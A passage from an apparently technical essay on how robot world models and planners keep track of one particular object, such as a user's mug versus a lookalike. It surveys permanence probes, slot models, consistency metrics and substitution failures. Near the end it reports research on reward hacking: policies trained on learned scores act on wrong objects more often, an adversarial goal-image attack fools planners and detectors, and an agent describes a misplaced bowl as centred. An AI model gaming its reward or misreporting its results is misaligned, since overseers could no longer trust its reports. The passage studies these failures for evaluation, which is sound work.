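For the grandmother's mug, restricting the plans is the best thing to try first. The user takes five close-up photographs that show the chip and the pattern from different sides, and the program matches each photograph to one of the mugs in the robot's camera image. If the matches split three to two between two mugs, or if even the best match is poor, the robot should show the user the camera image and ask them to tap the right mug.

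## Keeping track of the object while it moves or is hidden

Once the user has tapped the right mug, the robot has to keep track of it until the task is done. The robot's arm will probably pass between the camera and the mug, and somebody may push a cereal box in front of the mug or drop the mug into a bag. Tracking means following the mug while the camera can see it, which the tracker in VAP mostly does. Object permanence means still representing a mug while it is behind the cereal box. Identity persistence means representing it as the same mug the user chose throughout the task.

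A system can have object permanence without identity persistence. If both mugs go behind the box, a system with permanence alone predicts that a mug will come out, and either mug would match that prediction.

### Testing whether a hidden object is still there

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested whether V-JEPA 2's predictions still contain an object after it disappears from view. They used the predictor that Meta trained with the encoder to fill in hidden parts of videos, and did not test the robot predictor of V-JEPA 2-AC. They call the test a belief probe, although all it does is compare distances:

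1. A program draws two short videos of a ball moving along a row. The videos are identical up to a certain frame. After that frame, the ball keeps moving in one video and vanishes in the other.
2. From that frame on, the program hides the strip that contains the ball's path. Everything still visible is the same in both videos.
3. The frozen encoder processes the visible part, and the frozen predictor fills in the embeddings $\hat z$ of the hidden strip.
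4. The encoder also processes each complete video, which gives the true embeddings of the strip with the ball, $z_{present}$, and without it, $z_{absent}$.
5. For every step of 0.27 seconds, the program looks at the patches where the ball should be. If $\hat z$ is closer to $z_{present}$ in L1 distance, the scene counts as "present".
6. The score is the share of 60 scenes that count as present. The scenes vary in the size of the ball and the number of other moving objects.

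As a control, Xie and Alanwar ran the same test on scenes in which no ball had ever appeared. Any "present" result there comes from bias. The table gives the share of scenes that counted as present, by time since the ball was last visible:

| Scene and model | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball, ViT-L (smallest) | 58% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Moving ball, ViT-H (middle) | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% |
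| Moving ball, ViT-g (largest) | 98% | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| Control for the moving ball, ViT-H | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Stationary ball, ViT-H | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% |
| Control for the stationary ball, ViT-H | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% |

All three model sizes lose track of the moving ball almost at once. They track the stationary ball for longer, but a trivial program that copied the last embedding from when the ball was visible would have had the ball counted as present in 97% to 98% of those scenes.

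The percentages make the loss look more abrupt than it is, because every scene counts as either present or absent, however close the comparison. Xie and Alanwar therefore also report a signed distance:

$$e=\frac{\|\hat z-z_{absent}\|_1-\|\hat z-z_{present}\|_1}{\|z_{present}-z_{absent}\|_1}$$

A positive $e$ means the prediction is closer to the video with the ball. For ViT-H, $e$ fell from 0.014 at the first step to −0.030 at the second, and this small change was enough to lower the result from 92% to 0%. In the control scenes $e$ was lower still, at −0.094, so the second-step prediction retained a weak trace of the ball.

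The result also depends on how much of the scene is visible. In another version, Xie and Alanwar showed the ball for longer, then hid it along with a random 90% of its surroundings, about the share hidden in V-JEPA's training. ViT-H then kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds, while the other two model sizes still lost it within 0.3 seconds. The predictor may fill a gap from neighbouring patches at the same instant whenever it can, and use earlier frames only when those patches are missing. A robot's camera normally shows the whole table, so the faster loss with the surroundings visible is probably the better guide to planning.

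### Information that the predictor leaves out

A simple classifier could tell from the encoder's embeddings whether the ball was present with 100% accuracy. When a box closed over the ball and moved away, the embeddings of the box still revealed its contents with 91% to 100% accuracy over the next 3.5 seconds. But when the predictor had to fill in the inside of the box as it opened, its output counted as showing the ball in 5% of scenes after half a second and in none after two seconds.

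The predictor's output retained some information about the ball, since a classifier trained on that output could separate scenes with a ball from control scenes at least 99% of the time. But the classifier trained on the encoder's embeddings found the ball in the same output in only 2% of scenes after half a second. As in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, information that a trained classifier can detect may have little effect on the distance that a planner minimises.

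Hands cause a problem earlier in the process, when the encoder embeds the video. Xie and Alanwar pasted a coin into videos of real open hands, and a classifier could detect it from the encoder's embeddings with 75–89% accuracy while the hand was open, but only 56–59% after it closed. A gripper that closes around a small key might hide it from the encoder in the same way, although the study did not include grippers.

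Training can add a missing ability to keep track of hidden objects. Xie and Alanwar trained only the predictor, for 3,000 steps, on artificial scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. Afterwards, the predictor's output contained the ball in 100% of test scenes for every hiding time up to 2.9 seconds, and in almost none of the control scenes. This is less impressive than it sounds because the same drawing program produced the training and test scenes, but the score was still 85% to 97% with backgrounds from natural video.

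The trained predictor was also slow to stop predicting the ball once it was gone. In a test where the final frames showed an empty strip, it still placed the ball in the gap in 65% to 100% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds. A planner that made this error could send the arm to fetch a mug that somebody had already taken away.

A high score on IntPhys-2019, a common benchmark, is poor evidence that a predictor will keep track of a hidden mug, because the scores barely reflect these differences. The benchmark pairs possible videos with impossible ones, and a model passes if its prediction error is higher on the impossible video. The box training raised ViT-H's score from 84.2% to 93.3%. Training on similar scenes without the box task raised it to 94.3%, but that predictor still lost track of the ball in a closed box. Training on a version in which nothing moved gave a score of 93.8%, but after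 1.07 seconds that predictor kept track of a moving ball in only 18% of scenes, compared with 88% for the one trained with moving objects.

Other kinds of model had related weaknesses. Cosmos-Predict1-4B, an Nvidia model that predicts a video piece by piece, kept a ball in a box when the box stood still but not when it moved. That would be a problem for an agent tracking a mug in a bag that someone carries across the kitchen.

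### Presence is not identity

The belief probe tests only whether the ball is present. One of its two videos contains the ball and the other contains nothing, so a predictor that turned a red ball into a slightly darker one would probably still be counted as having kept the ball.

An identity version of this test would need a different pair of videos. In both, the user's mug would go behind a box. The same mug would come out in one video, and the lookalike would come out in the other. The program would then check which video the prediction resembled more. This works only if the encoder separates the two mugs. If it doesn't, the two reference embeddings are nearly equal, the denominator of $e$ is close to zero, and the result is meaningless. Xie and Alanwar did not run such a test.

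### Slots that wait for their object

Object slots give a more direct way to measure identity. If slot 2 holds the user's mug before the arm covers it, slot 2 should hold the same mug afterwards. Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026), in *iSEE*, call this same-slot return and measure it over a set of occlusions $\mathcal{O}$:

$$\mathrm{SAME}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{o\in\mathcal{O}}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{slot after }o=\text{slot before }o\right]$$

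Ordinary slot models do badly on this test because they update every slot on every frame. When a box covers the mug, the mug's slot absorbs whatever is now visible in that place and gradually becomes a slot for the box. The iSEE model changes this in four ways:

1. It splits each slot into 60 numbers for appearance and 4 for position.
2. On each frame, it measures how strongly the slot responds to the image and divides that by the slot's own highest earlier response.
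3. If the response near the object's last place falls below half of its earlier peak, the model freezes the appearance numbers. It starts updating them again when the response anywhere in the frame exceeds 90% of its peak.
4. Meanwhile, a small network called the walker keeps changing the position numbers. It follows whatever now covers the object, so if a cone slides away with a ball inside, the estimated position of the ball moves with the cone.

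When an object returns to its slot, its new position shows where the walker should have ended up. The walker learns from these reappearances, so hidden objects don't need labels.

The main test used LA-CATER, a set of computer-drawn videos in which simple shapes pass behind each other and cones cover and carry them. SlotContrast is the slot model that iSEE builds on, and RAM is a tracker that learned from labelled boxes and identities. With a fixed camera, the rates of same-slot return were:

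| Time hidden | SlotContrast | iSEE | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1.0 s | 63.4% | 95.1% | 90.2% |
| 1.0 to 2.1 s | 27.3% | 86.4% | 95.5% |
| 2.1 to 4.2 s | 20.4% | 91.8% | 85.7% |
| Over 4.2 s | 23.9% | 77.5% | 88.7% |

Overall, iSEE returned 86% of objects to their own slot, compared with 32% for SlotContrast. Most of the gain came from the freezing rule, which alone raised SlotContrast to 78%.

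Paudel and colleagues also report association accuracy, which measures how consistently one track stays with one real object over a whole clip. For objects that disappeared completely, iSEE scored 82.9 and SlotContrast 61.3 with a fixed camera. With a moving camera, the scores were 71.7 and 48.1. Adding only the freezing rule to SlotContrast raised its score to 80.0 with the fixed camera but only 57.1 with the moving one, so iSEE's other changes matter mainly when the camera moves, as a camera on a robot's wrist or head does most of the time.

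Real video was harder. In KITTI, a collection of driving videos, iSEE returned 48.4% of cars to their slot after an occlusion, compared with 29.0% for SlotContrast and 87.1% for RAM, a tracker trained with labels. The exact rates are uncertain because KITTI has only 39 such occlusions, but the gap between iSEE and RAM is large.

Paudel and colleagues describe the failure that matters most for the two mugs, in which a slot attaches to a similar object while its own is hidden. Suppose the slot's response to the user's mug peaked at 0.80. When the arm covers the mug, the response falls to 0.30 and the model freezes the slot's appearance. If the lookalike then comes into view and draws a response of 0.74, or 92.5% of the peak, the model releases the slot onto the wrong mug. The position numbers reduce this risk because a slot responds less to an object far from its own object's predicted position,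 but they help little when both mugs are behind the same box.

### Objects that return changed

Some world models generate video, which makes identity errors easier to see. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 150 kinds of animated scene to test such models. The model receives the first half of each animation and has to generate the second half.

In one scene, three coloured balls roll in parallel lanes into a tunnel and must come out with their colours, order and number unchanged. Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 added a fourth ball and put the balls in the wrong lanes. In another scene, three identical cups stand on a turntable with a ball under the front one. After half a turn, that cup is at the back, and the model has to lift it. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 turned the table correctly, but then lifted the cup at the front and revealed the ball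 there. Because the cups look the same, only their movement can identify the right one, and the model kept the ball at its original position on the screen instead of moving it with its cup.

Zhang and colleagues then trained an open model from Nvidia on 1.5 million of these animations. The resulting model, PWM-WROP, handled both scenes correctly. Twenty people compared the outputs of 14 models in pairs without knowing which model had produced which output, and PWM-WROP came third. It came first among the four models that directly continue a video, and its lead over the next one corresponds to winning about 78% of comparisons.

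This ranking is only indirect evidence about identity. The raters judged natural motion and agreement with the written prompt along with object permanence, and they made just 361 comparisons. PWM-WROP had also trained on the same 150 kinds of scene used in the test. The study did not rank the original Nvidia model, so it can't show how much of the result came from the training. It does provide a set of tests in which the wrong object is a possible answer, which is rare among video tests.

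Objects also disappear when the camera turns away. Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, test whether processes such as pouring water or melting ice continue in a generated world while the camera looks elsewhere. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *World Observer*, describe four ways in which a moving object can go wrong when the camera turns away and back:

- Frame-locked: the object stays in the picture when it should have left.
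- Lost: the object never comes back.
- Frozen: the object comes back where it was last seen, as if no time had passed.
- Impostor: the object comes back in a plausible state that doesn't match what happened to it.

Choi and colleagues use "impostor" to mean wrong movement rather than a lookalike object. The right mug would therefore be an impostor if it were in the wrong place, while a lookalike might pass if its position were correct. They score out-of-view objects by comparing positions in 3D space, which can't establish that the object that returned is the one that left.

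Their own system generates a second video alongside the main one. This "observer" is a 360-degree view in which an object remains visible after the main camera has turned away. On 100 computer-drawn test sequences, the scores were:

| Version | Objects leave and return as they should | Movement matches the true movement | Movement continues from before |
|---|---|---|---|
| No observer | 0.674 | 0.387 | 0.430 |
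| One observer | 0.580 | 0.531 | 0.526 |
| Several observers | 0.722 | 0.528 | 0.457 |

Without an observer, more objects came back than with one, but their movement was less accurate. A test that only counted returning objects would have scored the worse version higher.

### Memory and geometry outside the video

Where each system stores an object's identity determines what can go wrong. A slot stores it in its number and its frozen appearance. The observer stores it in a continuous but coarse picture, with at most a quarter of the main video's pixels. To restore detail, Choi and colleagues add four sharp crops from the first moment of the scene. If the chip on the user's mug faced away from the camera at that moment, the crops wouldn't show it.

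A third option is to keep the list of objects in a record that no video model can change. *WorldWeave* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds a 3D world in which every object has a permanent identity number, a shape and a position. To make a video, the program moves a virtual camera through this world and records the distance to each visible surface in depth maps. A video generator then uses these maps to produce the frames. The generator can read the 3D world but never writes to it, so an error in one frame can't alter the record.

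This helped when the camera returned to places it had already shown. WorldWeave scored 2.30 on a measure of memory across revisits, compared with 0.44 for the same video generator without the 3D world and 2.21 for the best competing world model. In a blind study of 20 selected cases, people rated WorldWeave's object consistency at 4.73 out of 5 and that competitor's at 3.42.

However, the identity numbers don't reach the generator. It receives depth, which has no colour, so two mugs of the same shape produce the same depth map and the generator could put either pattern on either mug. Huang and colleagues list long-term appearance memory and moving objects as future work. For a robot, such a memory would serve much the same purpose as GOAT's map.

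### Scores for subject consistency

Video benchmarks often include a score called subject consistency, which looks like a measure of identity persistence. *WorldArena* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, computes a DINO embedding $f_t$ for every frame and averages its similarity to the first frame and to the previous one:

$$S=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{\cos(f_t,f_1)+\cos(f_t,f_{t-1})}{2}$$

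*Memento* (2026) uses nearly the same formula on sampled frames. *WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark for driving models, also compares neighbouring frames with DINO and interprets a high score as preserved "semantic identity". That could mean only that a mug is still a mug, which isn't enough for a robot that needs one particular mug.

*WorldArena* points out that the formula gives nearly still video a high score, and therefore lowers the score when there is too little motion. This correction doesn't help with a switch between similar objects.

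Suppose a video has 101 frames, and a lookalike replaces the user's mug halfway through, while the arm hides it. The similarity is 0.98 between two views of the user's mug, 0.99 between neighbouring frames, and 0.96 between the two mugs. Without the switch, the score is (0.98 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.985. The switch lowers the average similarity to the first frame to 0.97, but it hardly changes the average between neighbours, because only one of those 100 comparisons spans the switch. The score therefore falls to about 0.980. This drop of 0.005 is easy to miss among ordinary differences between videos, and it would be smaller still if the mug filled only a small part of the frame.

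*Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation* (2026) confirmed this weakness with a controlled test on 30-second videos in which 20 geometric shapes enter one after another. The test deformed a growing share of the shapes, but the standard subject-consistency score stayed almost the same.

Cropping the object first makes the score more sensitive. *VideoMemory* (2026) finds a prop in each shot and compares the DINOv2 embedding of that region with the one from the first shot. *Custom Forcing* (2026) separates stability over time from identity, which the usual score mixes together. It uses subject consistency to measure stability, and compares the video with five reference images of the subject to measure identity. A video that shows a lookalike throughout would score well on stability, but the comparison with the reference images could reveal the wrong identity.

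Even the better scores are circular if the encoder gives lookalikes nearly the same embeddings. Replacing the user's mug with the lookalike then hardly changes the embeddings in the formula, so a model can score high whether it kept the mug or swapped it. If the planner uses the same encoder, it also fails to detect the swap, and the benchmark result makes the failure look like a success.

Training on such a score could spread the problem to the video model. *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation* proposes an object-level score that finds objects with Grounding DINO, follows them with SAM 2 and compares them with DINOv3, and uses the score as a reward for training video generators. The reward penalises only changes that DINOv3 registers, so it does not train a generator to preserve details that DINOv3 ignores. If SAM 2 switches to another object partway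 through, the score compares two different objects.

A team can test a consistency score before relying on it by filming two sets of videos. In the first set, the user's mug passes behind a box. The second set repeats the movement, but the team swaps in the lookalike while the box hides the mug. If the scores of the two sets overlap, the team can't rely on the score to tell these mugs apart. In simulation, the program already has the true identity of every object, so the team can count switches directly without an encoder.

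### An identity switch inside a plan

A planner's predictions can also switch one mug for another while the real mugs stay where they are. Suppose carrying a mug to the tray takes it briefly behind the cereal box. The predicted mug may come out without its chip or with the other mug's pattern.

The earlier example of the goal cost shows the effect. There, the lookalike in exactly the right place has a cost of 0.09, and the user's mug has a cost of $0.01d^2$ when it is $d$ centimetres away. Now let each mug turn into the other during the prediction with probability $s$. On average, the identity part of the cost is $0.09s$ for a plan that moves the right mug and $0.09(1-s)$ for a plan that moves the lookalike. The lookalike has the lower expected cost when

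$$0.01d^2>0.09\,(1-2s)$$

which means that $d$ is greater than $3\sqrt{1-2s}$ centimetres:

| Chance of a switch, $s$ | Distance at which the lookalike wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 cm |
| 0.1 | 2.7 cm |
| 0.25 | 2.1 cm |
| 0.5 | 0 cm |

A predictor that blends the two mugs' embeddings has the same effect as one that switches the mugs. If its output lies a fraction $s$ of the way from one mug's embedding to the other's, the squared distances are $0.09s^2$ and $0.09(1-s)^2$, and their difference is again $0.09(1-2s)$. At $s=0.5$, the predictor gives both mugs the same average embedding when they are hidden. The planner then can't distinguish them, even if the encoder separates the real mugs perfectly.

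With slots, a switch can send the arm to the wrong place. Suppose the plan is to move the object in slot 2, the user's mug, to the tray. While the arm covers the mug, the slot's estimated position drifts to the lookalike, but its appearance stays frozen. That appearance matches the goal exactly, so the cost does not reflect the error, and the planner directs the gripper to the lookalike. Paudel and colleagues used slots to plan how to arrange objects into a star, but the objects moved only in the model's predictions, and the planner could assign any object to any point of the star.

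Longer plans give a model more chances to confuse one object with another. If a model returns an object to its slot after 86% of occlusions, and the occlusions are independent, it will still have the right object after three of them only 64% of the time. V-JEPA 2-AC reduces this risk by planning one movement ahead and then taking a new picture. But one wrong decision when closing the gripper is enough to grasp the wrong object, and the model can't tell from a new picture which of two duplicates came out from behind the box.

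The safest arrangement is to keep the user's choice outside the predictor, by filtering the plans with a tracker that works on the real camera images. This works for as long as the tracker has the mug in view, so the planner should also prefer movements that don't hide it. If $h$ is the number of steps in which a plan would cover the mug, the planner can minimise

$$C'=C+\eta\,h$$

If a detour around the front of the mug adds 0.05 to the goal cost and keeps the mug visible for two more steps, the planner will take it when $\eta$ is greater than 0.025. A second camera on the other side of the table reduces the number of hidden steps without a detour, much as Choi and colleagues' observer does in generated video. With the lent key and its copy, that camera may be the only way to keep track of which key was chosen once the arm has passed in front of them.

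## Recognising when an agent has used a lookalike

Suppose the robot finishes with the lookalike mug on the tray. This is lookalike substitution, in which an agent uses another object of the same category to meet a goal for one particular object. The final scene doesn't show why it happened, and the remedy depends on the cause. A better encoder won't help if the robot lost track of the right mug behind the cereal box, and a better tracker won't help if the user only asked for "a mug".

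### Five causes and how to separate them

| Cause | What an observer would see | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The goal accepts either mug, because the encoder merges them or the goal cost gives their difference too little weight | The robot takes whichever mug is closer or easier to move | Put both mugs side by side and swap their places. The choice follows the place, not the mug |
| The goal separates the mugs, but recognition errs | The robot is usually right, and its mistakes cluster at certain angles or in certain light | Repeat the side-by-side test with a clear, close view. Most of the mistakes disappear |
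| The search stops at the first plausible match | The robot takes the first mug it meets and never looks at the other | Change which mug it meets first, then show it both at once. It now picks the right one |
| The robot loses track of the mug midway | It heads for the right mug, then changes to the other, often after something blocks the view | Repeat the task with nothing in the way |
| The instruction never singled out one mug | The robot goes straight to a mug that fits the instruction | Give several people the same instruction. They also disagree |

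The side-by-side test is the best first test because it removes the search and leaves little chance to lose track. Both mugs should be equally far from the gripper, with their handles at the same angle. In 20 trials, a robot that chose at random would be right 15 or more times only about 2% of the time. Swapping the mugs' positions matters because a robot that always takes the left mug would otherwise seem to recognise the user's. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) took a similar precaution in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* by testing robots on unfamiliar pairings of object and location.

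If the robot fails this test, the team can replace the reference image of the user's mug with one of the lookalike. If the robot's choices stay the same, the image isn't influencing which mug it takes. Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran this check on a cup-selecting robot in *What Matters, When?*. When they replaced the image of the target with one of another cup, the robot went from choosing that other cup in 0–1% of trials to choosing it in 35–91%. The image therefore influenced the choice, but much more reliably in some conditions than in others.

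Removing the lookalike from the room is less informative. If the robot then fetches the user's mug, it can evidently reach, grip and place it, so the earlier failure depended on the lookalike being there. But this would happen with any of the five causes, so the result doesn't show which one caused the failure. Removing the user's mug tests whether the robot can report that the target is missing rather than bring a substitute.

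Several causes can also combine. A robot with mediocre recognition makes more mistakes if it stops at the first match, so fixing either problem would help.

### Searching for a pictured object

In *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation*, a robot shown a picture of a bed fails if it stops at a different bed. The targets are chairs, couches, beds, toilets, plants and televisions in 3D scans of real buildings. The paper's baseline, a network trained by trial and error for 3.5 billion steps, did well in the training buildings but found the right object in only 5.5% of episodes in new ones.

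Results have improved a great deal since 2022. *AnyImageNav* (Deng, Yuan and Fang, 2026) reports 82.6% over 1,000 episodes, compared with 78.4% for the best earlier system. The robot uses DINOv2 patch features to check whether its current view resembles the goal image. If it does, a 3D vision model estimates where the goal image was taken from. The robot goes to that spot if the model's confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise keeps exploring.

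They sorted all 174 failures by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right area, but a wrong estimate of the camera's position or direction | 55 | 31.6% |
| Goal not found | 46 | 26.4% |
| Robot stuck | 34 | 19.5% |
| Premature acceptance of a similar place | 26 | 15.0% |
| Right area rejected | 13 | 7.5% |

Premature acceptance is the failure type closest to lookalike substitution. It affected 2.6% of all episodes, mostly in buildings with symmetric furniture or identically decorated rooms. The rate would probably be much higher for mugs, because the targets in these episodes never move and the goal photographs show the room around them. These errors also involve mistaking one place for another, so the breakdown doesn't show how often the robot confused two chairs in the same room.

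Personalized Instance-based Navigation removes the help from the background. Barsellotti, Bigazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Instance-based Navigation Toward User-Specific Objects in Realistic Environments*, added 338 objects, such as mugs, keys, wallets and teddy bears, to scanned buildings. The agent receives three pictures of the target on a plain background, or three written descriptions. Up to six other objects of the same category are on the same floor, along with up to 13 objects of other kinds. The agent succeeds if it stops within a metre of the target in at most 1,000 steps. The team also counted how often it stopped within a metre of a different object of the target's category:

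| Agent | Goal | Right object | Wrong object of the same category | Right object, with no lookalikes present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Images | 14.8% | 26.2% | 23.1% |
| CLIP | Images | 9.6% | 13.3% | 11.2% |
| ZSON | Images | 9.1% | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| RIM | Images | 8.8% | 13.4% | 10.4% |
| OWL | Text | 7.3% | 12.7% | 8.2% |
| RIM | Text | 7.1% | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| CLIP | Text | 3.1% | 9.3% | 3.4% |

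Every agent in the study, including several weaker ones not shown in this table, stopped at another object of the target's category more often than at the target itself. The DINOv2 agent was good at finding the category. Of the camera views it accepted as a match, 55% contained the target, 42% contained another object of the same category and under 3% contained neither.

Lookalikes explain only part of the low success rates. The DINOv2 agent stopped at the wrong teddy bear or mug in 26% of episodes. Removing the lookalikes eliminated these errors but raised its success rate by only about 8 percentage points. Most of those episodes would evidently have failed anyway, for example because the agent never came across the target. These agents date from 2024, and newer encoders might do better. *PInVerify* (2026) uses objects from the same collection to test recognition without the search. Its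 3,000 pairs of views are split equally between pairs showing the same object, two objects of one category, and objects from different categories.

### The cost of stopping at the first match

The DINOv2 agent goes to the first thing whose similarity to the reference images passes a threshold, so it never compares one candidate with another. A small model can separate the damage from this rule from the damage caused by poor recognition. Suppose the agent meets the target and $n$ lookalikes in random order. It accepts the target with probability $t$ and each lookalike with probability $f$. If $k$ lookalikes come before the target, the agent must reject all of them, so the chance that it ends at the right object is

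$$P=\frac{t}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}(1-f)^k=\frac{t\left(1-(1-f)^{n+1}\right)}{(n+1)f}$$

With six lookalikes, $t=0.9$ and $f=0.2$, the agent ends at the right object 51% of the time. If it looked at all seven objects and then chose the one with the highest score, the same recogniser would be right about 77% of the time, assuming the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Stopping early accounts for the 26-point difference, and recognition errors account for the 23% of runs that still fail. Looking at every object makes the agent walk further, and it can only compare the objects it finds.

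### Goals given in words

Success rates for image goals don't carry over to written ones. UniGoal, a navigation system that accepts both, found the right object in 60.2% of episodes with image goals. *Context-Nav* (Jang and Kim, 2026) reports that UniGoal succeeded in 20.2% of episodes with written descriptions of objects from the same task, compared with 26.2% for the paper's own system. That system first explores the areas that best match the whole description. When it finds a candidate, it uses a vision-language model to check the object's colour and shape, then a 3D map to check relations such as "left of the bed". Because "left of" depends on where the speaker stood, the system tries many possible viewpoints and accepts the candidate if all the relations hold from at least one of them.

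Jang and Kim also used CoIN-Bench, a test in which every scene contains several objects of the target's category. The descriptions are shorter, and the robot has to stop within 25 centimetres of the target in at most 500 steps. Success ranged from 11.3% to 20.3% across three parts. On the highest-scoring part, success fell to 12.5% without the colour and shape check, because the robot accepted lookalikes. It fell to 12.0% without the check on surroundings.

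The paper describes three main types of failure (planning, detection and ambiguity) but doesn't count how often each occurs. In the ambiguous episodes, several objects of the same category still fitted the description after the robot had finished looking. The robot may have stopped too early, if walking around the furniture would have revealed which dresser had the mirror. Or the instruction may have been too vague, if two dressers would fit it from every side, in which case the robot needed to ask which one was meant.

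*Ask When It Pays* (2026) deliberately uses vague instructions. The agent is given the instruction "Find a laptop" in a building with several laptops and has to ask questions to learn which one the user means. If it stops at the wrong laptop without asking, better vision would not have prevented the mistake.

*ProCompNav* (2026) combines questions to the user with comparisons between candidates, and reports the highest success rates on all three parts of CoIN-Bench. It is unclear how much the comparisons contribute. The paper's results table includes 3D-Mem, which compares candidates without asking questions. 3D-Mem beat Context-Nav on one part of the benchmark (15.9% to 13.5%) but lost on the other two.

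Some failure counts come from robots that look for any object of a named category, so they are weak evidence about lookalikes. In *Decide Before You Move* (2026), 72 of 178 failures ended at an object that the robot had mistaken for the target. The share of such failures can depend heavily on the rest of the system. In *ScheNav* (2026), committing to a wrong object made up 16.3% of failures when the robot had a rough map of the building and 74.1% when it had no guidance. The 15% in AnyImageNav could likewise change if the robot became better at finding its goals or at not getting stuck.

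### The wrong object in the gripper

A lookalike can disrupt one stage of a robot arm's task without affecting the others. Chavan and colleagues measured this in September 2026 with ACT, a network that learns to imitate demonstrations. They trained it on 100 simulated demonstrations per task, with no competing objects in view. In their harder task, the robot had to put an object into a container, and both could be anywhere on the table. It succeeded in 99.7% of trials when no other objects were on the table.

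When the scene included three other objects of the target's colour, the robot picked up the target in only 39.2% of trials. Once it had the right object, it lifted it 93.8% of the time and then placed it correctly 95.5% of the time. When the scene instead included two other containers of the same shape as the right one, the robot picked up the object 97.5% of the time but placed it correctly in only 33.9% of those cases. The robot could still carry out each movement, but often used the wrong object or container.

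The choice of object depended mostly on colour, and the choice of container on shape. Chavan and colleagues caution that this may hold only for the objects they used. A test with two mugs also needs a second tray, since a robot can carry the right mug to the wrong place.

Success on the harder task fell to 14.0% when every kind of competitor was present at once. Pasting pictures of competitors into the training images raised success to 64.0%. On a real arm, the original network succeeded in 33 of 40 trials without competitors and in none of 40 with them. A version that also received pictures of the target and the container succeeded in 25 of 40.

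Testing an agent with ordinary clutter doesn't reliably show whether it can handle lookalikes. In *Towards Fine-Grained Object Manipulation* (2026), a method called S²-Diffusion coped well with unrelated objects on the table, but its success rate and those of two other methods fell to between 13% and 50% when objects similar to the target were added.

*World Action Agent* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of an agent losing track of its target midway through a task. The agent, which uses a vision-language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, to operate a robot arm from written instructions, was told to move the patterned bowl that stood on a cabinet. By the 22nd turn it was approaching another bowl, on the stove, and by the 41st it was trying to grasp a ramekin. The instruction had singled out one bowl by its location, so vagueness wasn't the cause. The team picked out this failure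 and two others from 200 episodes, so it shows that such switches happen but not how often.

### Evidence from latent planners

No published study appears to show a latent world-model planner completing an instance goal with a lookalike. The agents described so far in this section choose objects with detectors, similarity thresholds, imitation or language models, not by ranking plans by latent distance. Their results show that lookalikes are hard for many robots, but not how often V-JEPA 2-AC would move the wrong mug. The condition derived earlier predicts when a planner should prefer the lookalike, but nobody has tested it by giving a robot two similar objects.

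Three studies of latent planners come close to testing whether an agent has used a lookalike. One of them, *World Models with Configurable Perception*, added objects that look like the relevant one and move in equally plausible ways. Planning success fell as these objects increased in number and moved more, and training the ordinary models on such scenes did not reliably restore it. But the reported success rates don't separate episodes that ended with the wrong object from other failures.

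*Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) found errors in the predictions of DINO-WM when unfamiliar objects were in view. In one example, the model erased the target, a green pepper, from the predicted scene. In another, it predicted that a failing plan would succeed. A planner could easily act on the wrong object after such an error, but neither example shows one object being substituted for another.

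The third study included a decoy and found no substitution. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026), a planner received a sentence naming a zone to reach, and the researchers swapped a decoy with the right zone. The agent ended closer to the named zone in all 300 episodes. This is good evidence that a latent planner can act on a distinction stated in its goal. But the task was easier than choosing between two mugs that share a name, because the zone's name ruled out the decoy. The goals also came from text instead of a photograph.

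### Why a detector with the same encoder reports success

A success detector is a program that decides whether the agent has met its goal. The simplest kind uses the planner's own encoder $f$. It reports success when the final camera image $x$ is close enough to the goal embedding $z_g$:

$$\|f(x)-z_g\|_2^2<\varepsilon$$

The planner has searched through thousands of candidate movements to minimise the same distance that the detector measures. If a low distance led the planner to the lookalike, the detector will measure a low distance too.

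Adjusting the threshold $\varepsilon$ may not help. In the earlier mug example, the lookalike in the right place was 0.09 from the goal and the user's own mug with its handle turned was 0.12 away, so any threshold that accepts the turned mug also accepts the lookalike. A threshold of 0.05 rejects the lookalike, but it also rejects the user's mug whenever it stands more than 2.2 cm from its place.

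A detector is useful to the extent that its mistakes differ from the planner's. Suppose the planner moves the wrong mug in 20% of trials. A detector that misses 10% of these substitutions, with errors independent of the planner's, would leave a mistake unnoticed in 2% of all trials. A detector that shares the planner's encoder could miss nearly all of the substitutions, because the embedding that caused the planner's mistake would also cause the detector's.

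*Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) describes an attack that changes a goal image in ways a person can't see, giving it the embedding of a different scene. The planner then heads for that other scene, and a detector with the same encoder would register the goal as reached.

Using a different network doesn't guarantee a better detector. *Robometer* (2026), which introduces a model for scoring robot videos, tested an older scoring model, RoboReward. In cluttered scenes, RoboReward frequently gave 5 out of 5 when the robot was handling something other than the target bowl.

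*CriticHack* (2026) shows that training robots on such scores can make them act on the wrong object more often. The starting policy for a drawer-opening task succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and acted on the wrong object in 14.1%. Both rates rose in all five training runs that used Robometer's scores as the reward. When the reward came from the simulator's record of task completion instead, the success rate rose at least as much and the wrong-object rate stayed the same.

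A success test based on the scores passed 89% of the wrong-object failures but only 73% of the real successes. If those rates applied to the starting policy, about as many wrong-object attempts as correct ones would pass (12.5% of all attempts against 12.6%). A team that relied on this test would greatly overestimate how often its robot succeeds.

An agent can wrongly judge that it has finished a task for simpler reasons. In another failure that Zhang and colleagues describe, the agent released a bowl near the edge of a plate and continued to describe it as centred, but the simulator counted the task as unfinished. A check that only asks the agent whether it has finished would have missed this mistake, and could also miss a substitution.

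### How much a wrong object matters

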